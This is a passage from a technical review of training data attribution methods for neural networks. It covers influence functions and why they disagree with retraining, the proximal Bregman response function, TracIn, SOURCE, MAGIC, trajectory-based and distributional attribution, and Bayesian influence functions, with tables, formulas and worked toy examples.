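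| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | not run | not run | not run |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
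| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Accuracy generally falls with depth. Weight decay helped every network on MNIST, but three of the five networks on CIFAR-10 did better without it. Each correlation comes from one query and 40 images, so values below about 0.31 are hard to distinguish from zero, and small differences between the deeper networks mean little.

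On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations between estimated and measured effects were below 0.15 for two queries. But the measured effects were unreliable too. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more epochs without deleting anything, the loss fell by 0.679 on one query and rose by 0.066 on the other. Changes of this size can hide the effect of deleting one photograph, so the researchers suggested measuring the effects of deleting groups of photographs instead.

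### Doubts about the validation procedure

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argue that the apparent fragility may come from how researchers validate the estimates. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found that width and depth had no significant effect on the estimates. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian still grew with both, so sharper curvature did not noticeably harm the estimates. They attribute the different result to the lack of statistical tests in the original study.

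But Epifano and colleagues' version may have been too easy to reveal an effect of depth, because they computed influence through the last layer alone and retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers fixed, fitting the last layer is a convex problem however deep the network is. In their larger experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy did fall sharply as the number of parameters grew, as Basu and colleagues had also found.

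They also criticise the use of Spearman correlation. The estimated and measured effects matched closely apart from their scale in one comparison on Iris, and differed greatly in another on MNIST, yet both comparisons had a rank correlation of about 0.85. This weakness of the metric makes influence functions look better than they are, so it cannot explain low correlations.

Epifano and colleagues have a stronger objection to the measured effects. Continuing to train from the trained weights is a good substitute for full retraining only if the model stays near its original minimum. After a deletion, the query's loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST during the extra training, which suggests that the MNIST model had left its minimum. The measured change may then have little to do with the deleted image. Basu and colleagues had reported that continued training and training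 from scratch gave similar results. Epifano and colleagues doubt that this holds for large models and data sets, though they could not establish exactly where the procedure fails.

### Five reasons for the mismatch

Bae and colleagues start from full retraining and change one thing at a time until they reach the influence estimate that researchers compute in practice. This splits the difference between the two into five parts: a warm-start gap, a proximity gap, a non-convergence gap, a linearisation error and a solver error. A gap is a change in the quantity being estimated, while an error is an inaccuracy in estimating it.

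The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original random weights (a cold start) and continuing from the trained weights (a warm start). Take a linear model with two weights, both initially zero, and two training examples with a target of 1. Example A has the input $(1,\,0)$ and example B has the input $(0,\,1)$. Training gives weights of $(1,\,1)$. If we delete B, nothing constrains the second weight, so a cold start leaves it at 0 and a warm start leaves it at 1. For a query identical to B, the prediction drops from 1 to 0 after a cold start but does not change after a warm start. The influence formula also predicts no change, because the model fits B perfectly and B's gradient is therefore zero.

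The proximity gap comes from damping. Adding $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal has the same effect as adding a penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the squared distance from the trained parameters. In the three-point example, deleting $(3,6)$ lowers the prediction at $x=2$ by 1.46. With $\lambda=1$, the penalty keeps the line closer to its original position, and the prediction falls by only 1.06. In a nearly flat direction with a curvature of 0.0001, a damping of 0.001 reduces the parameters' movement to an eleventh of what it would be without damping.

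If training stops before the minimum, continuing it without one example mixes the effect of the deletion with the effect of more training, which is called the non-convergence gap. Suppose we stop fitting the three-point line at $\theta=1$, where the prediction at $x=2$ is 2. If we delete $(1,1)$ and then train to the minimum, the prediction rises to 2.75. It would have risen to 2.71 without the deletion, so nearly all of the change comes from the extra training. Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining here because they leave out the effect of extra training.

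Linearisation error comes from assuming that the parameters change at a constant rate as an example's weight falls to zero. It is the only source of error for the three-point line, which was fitted to its minimum without damping, so it accounts for the whole difference between the estimated drop of 0.69 after deleting $(3,6)$ and the true drop of 1.46.

Solver error is the inaccuracy of the computed inverse-Hessian-vector product. In the two-pixel example, ten terms of LiSSA gave a score of −0.91, whereas the exact score was −2.82.

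Bae and colleagues measured all five parts by deleting 20 random training examples, one at a time, and comparing the models' outputs on the training set. All five were small in logistic regression, but in neural networks the three gaps were larger than the two errors, usually by at least a factor of ten. The networks included image classifiers, an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its input) and a two-layer transformer trained on the Penn Treebank text collection. The non-convergence gap was the largest for the transformer, which they trained for only ten epochs to avoid overfitting.

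They then varied the settings of an MLP on MNIST. Wider networks had a smaller linearisation error because they behave more like linear models, while depth had no clear effect. More weight decay reduced every part of the mismatch. More damping reduced both errors but enlarged the proximity gap, so the calculation became more accurate but the quantity it estimates moved further from the result of retraining.

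### The proximal Bregman response function

The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is what remains of the original question after the three gaps. Let $\theta$ be the trained parameters, whether or not training has converged, and let $h(x,\vartheta)$ be the network's output. With an extra weight of $\varepsilon$ on training example $z_k$, the PBRF is

$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}}(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_{\vartheta}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(h(x_i,\vartheta),\,h(x_i,\theta)\big)+\varepsilon\,L(z_k,\vartheta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\vartheta-\theta\|^2\Big]$$

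As before, $\varepsilon=-1/n$ corresponds to deleting the example.

The sum over $D_i$ keeps the model's outputs on the training inputs close to their current values. $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at a new output $y$ rises above a straight-line extrapolation from the old output $y^{\text{old}}$:

$$D_i(y,y^{\text{old}})=L_i(y)-L_i(y^{\text{old}})-\nabla L_i(y^{\text{old}})^\top(y-y^{\text{old}})$$

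For half the squared error, this is half the squared difference between the new and old outputs, and the training label cancels out. For a softmax classifier, it has the same effect as training on the model's old probabilities instead of the labels, as in the refit for representer point selection.

The term $\varepsilon\,L(z_k,\vartheta)$ changes the weight of the chosen example. When $\varepsilon$ is negative, a higher loss on that example lowers the objective. The remaining term is the damping penalty, which keeps the parameters close to their trained values.

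The argument that damped Gauss-Newton influence approximates the PBRF starts at $\varepsilon=0$. If the loss is convex in the outputs, the divergences and the penalty cannot be negative, and both are zero at $\vartheta=\theta$. The trained parameters therefore minimize the PBRF objective even if they do not minimize the training loss. The ordinary derivation also requires the parameters to be at a minimum of its objective, but that objective is the training loss, so unfinished training violates the requirement.

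The curvature at this minimum follows from the chain rule that splits the Hessian into a part from the loss and a part from the network. The network's part contains the derivative of the objective with respect to the outputs, and the derivative of each $D_i$ is zero when the new and old outputs are equal. Only the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$ remains, and the penalty adds $\lambda I$. Repeating the derivation of the influence function then gives

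$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}}(\varepsilon)-\theta\approx-\varepsilon\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_k,\theta)$$

This is exactly the damped Gauss-Newton estimate. The Gauss-Newton Hessian and the damping are therefore part of the PBRF's definition, whereas they are approximations in the original leave-one-out problem.

### Does the PBRF answer a useful question?

Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates of the change in test loss with three measured versions of that change. The table gives Pearson correlations for networks trained on MNIST, with Spearman correlations in brackets.

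| Measured change | MLP | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the original initialisation | −0.55 (0.01) | −0.19 (0.12) | −0.16 (−0.08) | 0.45 (−0.07) | 0.09 (−0.06) |
| Continuing from the trained weights | 0.22 (0.35) | 0.32 (0.25) | 0.51 (0.58) | −0.28 (−0.51) | 0.02 (0.09) |
| PBRF | 0.98 (0.99) | 0.93 (0.52) | 0.99 (0.99) | 0.98 (0.77) | 0.81 (0.76) |

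The estimates match the PBRF far better than they match either form of retraining. With 20 deletions per network, a correlation must be at least about 0.44 to be distinguishable from zero, and most of the retraining correlations are lower. Basu and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.83 for LeNet when they continued training from the trained weights, compared with 0.32 here. They tested the most influential images on a query with a high loss, whereas Bae and colleagues deleted images at random, which may explain part of the difference.

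One retraining run may not reveal the tiny effect of deleting a random MNIST image, so the near-zero correlations do not prove that influence functions estimate the wrong thing. Sindlinger and colleagues argue that the usual fixes for the Hessian move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect, and that this effect is itself a questionable target.

High agreement with the PBRF can show that the influence calculation is accurate for a given damping strength $\lambda$, but not that this $\lambda$ suits the user's purpose. The PBRF and the influence estimate use the same damping, and increasing it brings them closer together because the parameters move less.

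The PBRF is a reasonable target for finding mislabelled examples, because the user only needs a list of examples to inspect, and Bae and colleagues show that the PBRF can help identify influential or mislabelled ones. It is much less suitable for finding out where a model learned something. In the two-weight model above, B is the only reason the model gives the right answer to the query, and a model retrained from scratch without B no longer gives that answer. But the PBRF for deleting B predicts no change, because it holds the current outputs in place, including those the model learned from B. It therefore measures how sensitive the finished model is to an example rather than what the model learned from that example.

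The same problem affects anyone who wants to remove an unwanted behaviour by deleting data and training a new model. They need to know what the new model will do, and a high correlation with the PBRF gives no direct evidence of that.

### How long the predictions last

Influence estimates may still predict what happens over a short period of further training. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) studied how quickly these predictions become less accurate as training continues.

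They first showed that the influence formula can apply even when the loss is non-convex. If the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, a slightly reweighted loss has a stationary point close to the original one, and the formula approximates its location. The main obstacle is that training on the reweighted loss is not guaranteed to reach this point.

Two training runs that begin almost identically can move steadily apart, because a small difference in the parameters changes each gradient and therefore each step that follows. Negative curvature amplifies the difference. In one set of ResNet experiments, the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian was about −5. With a learning rate of 0.01, a gradient step multiplies a difference along such a direction by 1.05. If the curvature stays the same, the difference grows about 130-fold in 100 steps.

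Schioppa and colleagues proved that the distance between the runs has an upper limit that grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates over all steps. They then measured the distance by continuing training from a checkpoint with and without extra weight on 16 training examples, using BERT on film-review sentences and ResNet on CIFAR-10. They used the same batches and random numbers in both runs to rule out chance differences, and the distance still grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

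One experiment tested the predictions by reducing the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn and tracking the loss on 16 queries. The changes in loss were then correlated with influence scores from the starting checkpoint, and the experiment was repeated nine times with different examples. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For ResNet, it started lower and declined steadily.

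Schioppa and colleagues conclude that researchers should report the accuracy of influence functions after a stated number of further training steps, rather than judge them by full retraining. This standard is useful to someone who plans to fine-tune the existing model briefly, but of little use to someone who plans to train a new one.

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar standard for users who have the finished model but no record of its training. The standard is the model's sensitivity to an example, measured through further training, with adjustments and averaging over runs. On tabular, image and text data, first-order gradient methods were sometimes accurate at first but became less accurate with more training. Influence functions were more stable but surprisingly inaccurate, so including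 the curvature did not guarantee a better prediction even for this more modest task.

### Groups of examples

Deleting a group often has a larger and more measurable effect than deleting one example. In the first-order formula, the gradients of the group's examples add up, and the same inverse Hessian multiplies all of them. The influence of a group $S$ is therefore the sum of its members' scores:

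$$\mathcal I(S,q)=\nabla L(q,\theta)^\top H^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla L(z_i,\theta)=\sum_{i\in S}\mathcal I(z_i,q)$$

This is convenient, because the most influential group of $k$ examples is then just the $k$ examples with the highest scores. But true effects do not generally add up. In the three-point example, suppose we delete both $(2,2)$ and $(3,6)$:

| Calculation | Change in the prediction at $x=2$ |
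|---|---|
| Sum of the two influence estimates | −0.52 |
| Sum of the two exact individual effects | −1.24 |
| Exact effect of deleting both | −2.21 |

Adding up the individual estimates would give the wrong total even if each one were exact. Deleting $(2,2)$ alone raises the prediction by 0.22, because the fitted line passes above that point. Once $(3,6)$ has been deleted, the line passes below $(2,2)$, and deleting that point lowers the prediction by 0.75.

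Koh and colleagues found that summed influence scores were highly correlated with the actual effects of removing groups of training examples, but consistently too small. This held across several data sets, kinds of group and group sizes. When a group is added instead, the sum tends to be too large. They confirmed these patterns theoretically only in restricted settings and showed that they need not hold in general. They left open whether the patterns hold in neural networks.

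Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add a correction for the curvature that disappears with the group. Let $s$ be the first-order estimate of the parameter shift, $p$ the fraction of the data removed and $H_S$ the average Hessian of the group's losses. Leaving out further terms of higher order in $p$, the corrected shift is

$$s+p\,H^{-1}H_S\,s$$

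The shift $s$ is a sum over the group's gradients, and $H_S$ is an average over the group's Hessians. So their product has a term for every pair of examples, in which one example's curvature changes the effect of the other's gradient. The correction requires only one more Hessian-vector product and inverse-Hessian-vector product. It assumes that the third derivatives of the loss are small.

In the three-point example, the correction changes the estimate for the pair from −0.52 to −0.92, which is still far from −2.21, because deleting two thirds of the data is too large a change for a second-order formula. The correction helped much more for logistic regression on MNIST, where it improved the correlation with retraining by over 55 percent when the group contained half of the training data. The gain was small for small random groups, but at least 15 percent for groups drawn from a single class,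 whose members push the model in similar directions.

For a neural network with two hidden layers, neither the first-order nor the second-order estimates correlated significantly with the results of retraining, and both were too small. The pairwise terms also make it harder to find the most influential group, because the highest individual scores no longer identify it. Basu and colleagues used an optimisation method to find groups with higher influence than the top-scoring examples. But they measured influence with their own second-order formula, so the test does not show that deleting these groups would have a larger effect than deleting the top-scoring examples.

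Summing scores can also hide opposing effects within a group. Suppose two examples have scores of 1 and 1, and another two have scores of −1 and 3. Both pairs total 2, but the members of the second pair have opposite effects. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) multiply each member's estimated parameter shift by the size of the group to get a cloud of points, and prove that the usual group estimate is the cloud's centre. The cloud's spread is the information lost in the sum. For a single query, they measure the spread as half the variance of the members' scores, which is 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second.

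Groups with a larger spread tended to have larger errors in their group estimates, measured against the PBRF. This was true for all three models tested: logistic regression, an MLP and a small image classifier called ResNet9. The test used 100 random groups per model, each containing 1 percent of the training data. This is only a correlation, so a group with a small spread can still have a poor estimate.

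Choi and colleagues use the same idea to improve the estimate. They divide the group into two clusters, compute the first-order parameter shift for each, and choose how far to move along each shift. This choice accounts for the group's own curvature, which the first-order estimate ignores. Without dividing the group, the same correction could only lengthen or shorten the group's overall shift.

They judged the predictions by $R^2$, which equals 1 for perfect predictions and, unlike rank correlation, falls when the predicted effects are the wrong size. With a single cluster, the correction improved on the plain sum for all three models. Using two clusters instead of one raised the median $R^2$ from 0.891 to 0.945 for logistic regression with 30 percent of the data removed, from 0.965 to 0.975 for ResNet9 with 1 percent removed, and from 0.993 to 0.995 for the MLP. The plain sum had already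 ranked the groups accurately, so the correction mainly improved the size of the predicted effects. Because the reference was again the PBRF, these results do not show how well the corrected estimates would predict a model trained from scratch without the group.

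## Estimates that follow the training run or average over many

An influence function uses gradients and curvature at the trained parameters. These don't show when the model trained on an example, the learning rate at the time, or how much of the example's effect later training undid. Methods that follow the training run recover this information. They still describe only one run, and the results may change with a different random seed, so other methods estimate the average influence over many runs.

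### How the order of training changes an example's effect

We can fit the three-point line again without the penalty, training on each point once, starting from $\theta=0$ with a learning rate of 0.1. A step on the point $(x,y)$ adds $0.1\,x(y-\theta x)$ to $\theta$. If the points come in the order $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$, $(3,6)$, $\theta$ moves from 0 to 0.10, then to 0.46, then to 1.85. In the reverse order it ends at 1.43.

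Each step also shrinks the effect of earlier steps. A step on a point with input $x$ multiplies any existing difference in $\theta$ by $1-0.1x^2$, which is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 for the three points. In the original order, $(1,1)$ raises $\theta$ by 0.1, but the next two steps reduce this to $0.1\times0.6\times0.1=0.006$. In the reverse order, $(1,1)$ comes last, when the line already passes above it, and lowers $\theta$ by 0.048. The influence formula does not capture this reversal because the final line passes above $(1,1)$ in both runs, so the point's gradient has the same sign.

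Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale, because developers usually pretrain them on one data set and fine-tune them on another. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* points out that influence functions computed on the combined data assume the final parameters are optimal for both sets, even though fine-tuning may have undone part of what the model learned in pretraining.

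### TracIn

TracIn credits each training example with the fall in the query's loss during the steps that used it. The table follows the line as it trains on the examples in their original order. The query is $x=2$, with a correct answer of 2, and its loss starts at 2.00.

| Point | Query's loss after the step | Fall in loss at that step | First-order estimate of the fall | Change in final loss if training skips the step |
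|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.62 | 0.38 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| (2, 2) | 0.58 | 1.04 | 1.30 | −0.12 |
| (3, 6) | 1.43 | −0.85 | 2.99 | −0.85 |

The falls in loss add up to 0.57, the total improvement over the run. But they do not predict what happens if training skips a step. Every step pushes $\theta$ up and the line ends too high, so skipping any one of them would lower the final loss. TracIn still counts $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ as helpful, because the loss fell when the model trained on them.

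Recording the exact falls is impractical because one would have to choose the query before training. Training also normally uses batches, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* calls the assumption of one example per step unrealistic. There is no obvious way to divide a batch's effect on the loss among its examples. TracIn therefore estimates each fall as the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients, which gives every example in a batch its own share. The estimate is poor for large steps. In the table, it has the wrong sign for $(3,6)$ because that step overshoots the query's target. Steps in real training are usually much smaller. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* compared the estimated and actual changes in loss at each step for 100 MNIST test images and found a correlation of 0.978.

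The practical version of TracIn sums over a few saved checkpoints $\theta_c$ instead of every step:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{c}\eta_c\,\nabla L(z,\theta_c)^\top\nabla L(q,\theta_c)$$

This requires one gradient per training example at each checkpoint and no Hessian. The TracIn paper recommends checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because the loss fluctuates very early in training and the gradients are tiny after convergence. On MNIST, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than scores from the last checkpoint did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the scores less accurate.

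The original evidence for TracIn came from a test of finding wrong labels, not from retraining. The researchers changed 10 percent of the CIFAR-10 training labels to plausible wrong ones and ranked the images by each image's influence on its own loss. The first 20 percent of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80 percent of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions and representer values. All three methods used only the last layer. By the end of training, the network fitted 99.6 percent of its training labels, including most of the wrong ones, so TracIn's advantage probably came from the earlier checkpoints.

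Unlike leave-one-out retraining, TracIn gives credit to duplicates. In the earlier case of a false sentence on a hundred pages, it credits each page with the fall in loss that occurred when the model trained on that page. The checkpoint formula can also score examples outside the training set. Such a score estimates how the example would have affected the loss if the model had trained on it at those checkpoints, so a high score is not evidence that the model trained on the example.

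### SOURCE

TracIn leaves out what later training does to an example's effect. Unrolled differentiation includes it by multiplying the effect of each step by the shrinkage from every later step. With many parameters, the factor $1-0.1x^2$ becomes the matrix $I-\eta_tH_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch at step $t$. For batches of size $b$ and a run of $T$ steps, the estimated shift in the final parameters after deleting $z$ is

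$$\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

The exact calculation requires the parameters from every step. According to the 2024 SOURCE paper, the largest model known to have been analyzed this way had only 300,000 parameters.

SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient, the average Hessian and the learning rate as constant within each. It also treats the gradients and Hessians at different steps as independent. For a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the long product of matrices then reduces to two simple factors for each eigenvector of the Hessian. If the curvature along the eigenvector is $\sigma$, the segment keeps a fraction $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$ of any effect from earlier segments. It multiplies the gradients of its own examples by

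$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

In the two-pixel classifier, the curvatures are 1.9 and 0.1. A segment of 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1 erases earlier effects in the first direction but keeps 37 percent of them in the second. For examples within the segment, the factor in the first direction is 0.53, the same as dividing by the curvature. In the second it is 6.3, whereas dividing by the curvature would give 10. The score is therefore −1.64 instead of −2.82, because 100 steps are too few for the full effect to develop in the second, slower direction.

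Damping has a similar effect. Adding $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$, here 0.1, to both curvatures gives a score of −1.24. An ordinary damped influence function is thus roughly SOURCE with a single segment, and engineers can use the length of training to choose $\lambda$, which they otherwise have to tune by hand. With two segments, SOURCE can also estimate how much of a pretraining example's effect remains after fine-tuning.

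The experiments used six checkpoints and approximated the curvature with EK-FAC. This took six times as much computation as ordinary EK-FAC influence. A variant reduces the computation by averaging the parameters within each segment and repeating the calculation only once per segment. SOURCE doesn't need the batch order, because it estimates an average over possible orders. In retraining tests on models with 560,000 to 120 million parameters, it predicted the effect of removing groups of examples better than earlier methods did. Its advantage was clearest for models that had not converged or had gone through several training stages.

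### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the derivative through the whole run exactly. They give each training example a weight, which is 1 if the example is in the training set and 0 if it is not. The entire training run then becomes a function $f(w)$ from the list of weights to the query's loss. Its derivative when every weight is 1 is the metagradient, and the predicted loss after removing a set $S$ is

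$$f(\mathbf 1)-\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

An algorithm called REPLAY computes the metagradient by working backwards through training:

1. Train the model and save the optimiser's state at intervals.
2. Starting from the end, rebuild the states between two checkpoints by running those training steps again. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to guide data collection for imitation learning, explains that this avoids storing every intermediate model.
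3. At each step, calculate how the query's loss would respond to a change in the weight of each example in the batch, and to a change in the state before the step.
4. Pass the response to the earlier state back one step, and continue until the start of training.

One backward pass gives a score for every training example and a prediction for every possible subset. But each query needs its own pass, which repeats the whole run and so takes at least as much computation as retraining the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the metagradients of many queries at once. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead carry the derivative forwards during training. This needs no earlier states, but each example or group that might be removed requires its own vector, with one entry per model parameter.

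MAGIC's predictions apply to one specific model. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial parameters, the batch order and every other random choice, so only the data weights can change the result. The training routine must also be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in a data weight roughly doubles the change in the output. Many standard routines are not smooth, but researchers can often find a slightly modified version that is.

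MAGIC predicts the effect of removing training data far better than earlier methods. When random sets of 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images were removed, its predicted losses for a ResNet-9 model had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the losses after retraining, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC predicted the size of the losses well, not only their order.

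These figures are not directly comparable with linear datamodeling scores from papers that retrain with new seeds, because fixing the seeds removes the noise that limits even a perfect method's score in those tests. Averaging MAGIC's predictions over several seeds would adapt it to the usual setting but multiply the computation.

An exact derivative can still poorly predict the effect of deleting an example. In the two-weight model from the previous section, example B alone determines the second weight. Suppose each training step closes a tenth of the gap between that weight and its target of 1. The weight reaches 0.65 after 10 steps and 0.995 after 50. Without B, it would stay at 0. The exact derivative predicts that deleting B lowers the weight by 0.39 after 10 steps but by only 0.03 after 50, because by then the weight ends up near 1 even if B counts slightly less in training. The high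 correlations on CIFAR-10 don't rule out this failure for unusual examples, since removing random images from a large data set rarely removes the only source of something the model learned.

### Where trajectory methods lose accuracy

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the error in unrolled estimates and examined its causes. Their ground truth is the effect of leaving one example out of one training step while keeping the rest of the run the same, as in the last column of the table for the line.

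Deng and colleagues found that existing methods make a large error because their formula assumes plain gradient descent, while most modern models train with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of the gradients and of their squares, and sets the size of each step by dividing the first average by the square root of the second. Removing an example changes both averages, and the changes carry over into later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a version that follows these changes, which takes about three times the memory and computation. The table gives rank correlations with the ground truth for models trained with AdamW.

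| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

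The estimates are more accurate at lower learning rates. They are also more accurate for examples used near the end of training, because fewer steps remain in which errors can build up. The best results are partly due to how little training took place. The MNIST networks trained for only 78 steps, so at the lowest learning rate in the table each weight could move by no more than about 0.001.

Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the first-order approximation. However, they also replace the Hessian with a matrix built from each batch's gradients, and the error they measure includes the effect of this substitution. MAGIC also uses a first-order approximation, but with exact derivatives. Its correlations were much higher, though on different tests, so a more accurate Hessian might remove some of the error.

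They advise matching the formula to the optimiser and being wary of scores for examples used long before the end of a run with a high learning rate. They also derive an error estimate that needs no retraining. On small MNIST networks, its correlation with the true error size was between 0.83 and 0.89.

When choosing training data, they recommend looking only a few steps ahead. At each step, their method estimates how every candidate in a batch would affect the validation loss $K$ steps later, then trains on the best candidates. On MNIST, the best $K$ was 5 for a learning rate of 0.01, 10 for 0.001 and 25 for 0.0001. Short-horizon scores matched or beat scores from a complete run in all four of their comparisons, two of which used Llama 3.2-1B, the largest model they tested.

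### Attribution over many possible runs

Fixing the random seed makes a leave-one-out effect well defined, but it doesn't show whether the effect would be the same with another seed. Suppose deleting an example changes the output by 1 on average, while the output varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 10. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 14, which hides the effect. Averaging 800 runs on each side reduces the standard error of the difference to 0.5.

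Mlodozeniec and colleagues showed this with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. They deleted single examples and compared the measured changes with predictions from unrolled differentiation. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs but approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds. They conclude that leave-one-out retraining is a valid but noisy test. This differs from the explanation that influence functions estimate another quantity, the PBRF, but both may be true. Because they tested unrolled differentiation on a tiny network, their result doesn't show that ordinary influence functions would do equally well in a large one.

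Distributional attribution treats training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the data set. An example's influence is how much removing it changes that distribution. One can measure the change in the average output, its variance or the whole distribution. In a small regression task, deleting one point made the predictions vary much more from run to run but moved their average only modestly, so a score based on averages would rank the point low.

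Training subsets can rank very differently by their effect on the average than by their effect on the variance. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed random subsets of the training data, only 8 percent of the subsets in the top 10 percent for effect on the average were also in the top 10 percent for effect on the variance. Chance would produce an overlap of about 10 percent. On MNIST the overlap was 11 percent. Only unrolled differentiation predicted the changes in variance well.

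#### How influence functions arise

Influence functions appear in this framework as the limit of unrolled differentiation. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the parameters at step $t$ change as one takes weight away from example $z$. Averaged over batches, a training step updates it as follows:

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH)\,r_t+\eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

The first term is what remains of earlier effects, and the second is the example's new contribution. Near a minimum, the Hessian and the gradient of $z$ barely change, so $r_t$ settles where the two terms balance:

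$$r=H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

This limit is the parameter shift from the ordinary derivation, before multiplying by $1/n$. If training on the three-point line with its penalty starts at the minimum with $r=0$ and uses a learning rate of 0.1, $r$ covers 57 percent of the distance to the limit in one step and 98 percent in five.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this result for non-convex losses. Their version requires the learning rate to decay suitably, training to approach a local minimum fast enough, and the gradient of $z$ to have no component in directions where the loss is flat. If training approaches a saddle point, they expect $r_t$ to grow without limit. In flat directions the response can depend on the history of the run, and influence functions omit that part of the response. In a test on the concrete data, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about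 0.9 late in training, and flat directions hardly mattered.

A separate proof models the trained parameters as a random draw from a distribution that strongly favours low loss. Under this model, the influence function is the best small shift of the parameters for turning draws for the original data into draws for slightly reweighted data.

These results justify training several models on the full data, shifting each by its own influence estimate, and treating the shifted models as an approximate sample of what retraining would produce. They don't imply that influence functions accurately predict any single retrained model. They also apply only to small changes in an example's weight, so they don't solve the problem with example B, for which the influence function and the fully unrolled derivative both approach zero.

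### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, also use a distribution of parameters, but they sample it around one trained model instead of training many. They move the parameters randomly near their trained values and record the losses. If a training example's loss and the query's loss tend to rise and fall together, training on the example should help the query. With the sign that makes helpful examples positive, the score is

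$$\mathcal I_{\text{Bayes}}(z,q)=\text{Cov}\big(L(z,\vartheta),\,L(q,\vartheta)\big)$$

where $\vartheta$ has a probability density proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^nL(z_i,\vartheta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\vartheta-\theta\|^2\Big)$$

The covariance comes from differentiating the query's average loss under this distribution with respect to the weight of $z$. The last term keeps the samples near the trained parameters $\theta$, as damping does. When the distribution is close to normal, the leading part of the covariance is the damped influence score, so the score can be approximated without computing the inverse Hessian. The covariance also includes the effect of curvature in the two losses themselves.

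For the three-point line with its penalty and $\gamma=0$, the covariance between the loss of $(3,6)$ and the prediction at $x=2$ is −0.69, the same as the influence estimate of the change after deletion. For the query's loss, with a correct answer of 2, the covariance is −0.42 and the influence estimate is −0.48. The true change is +0.03, so the extra curvature brings the estimate slightly closer but leaves the sign wrong.

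The sampling method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, works like training with added noise:

1. Start a chain at the trained parameters.
2. Compute the loss of every candidate training example and every query at the current parameters.
3. Take a small gradient step on a random training batch, with a pull back towards the trained parameters, and add normally distributed noise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and run several chains. The first draws of each chain may need discarding.
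5. Compute the covariance between each training example's recorded losses and each query's.

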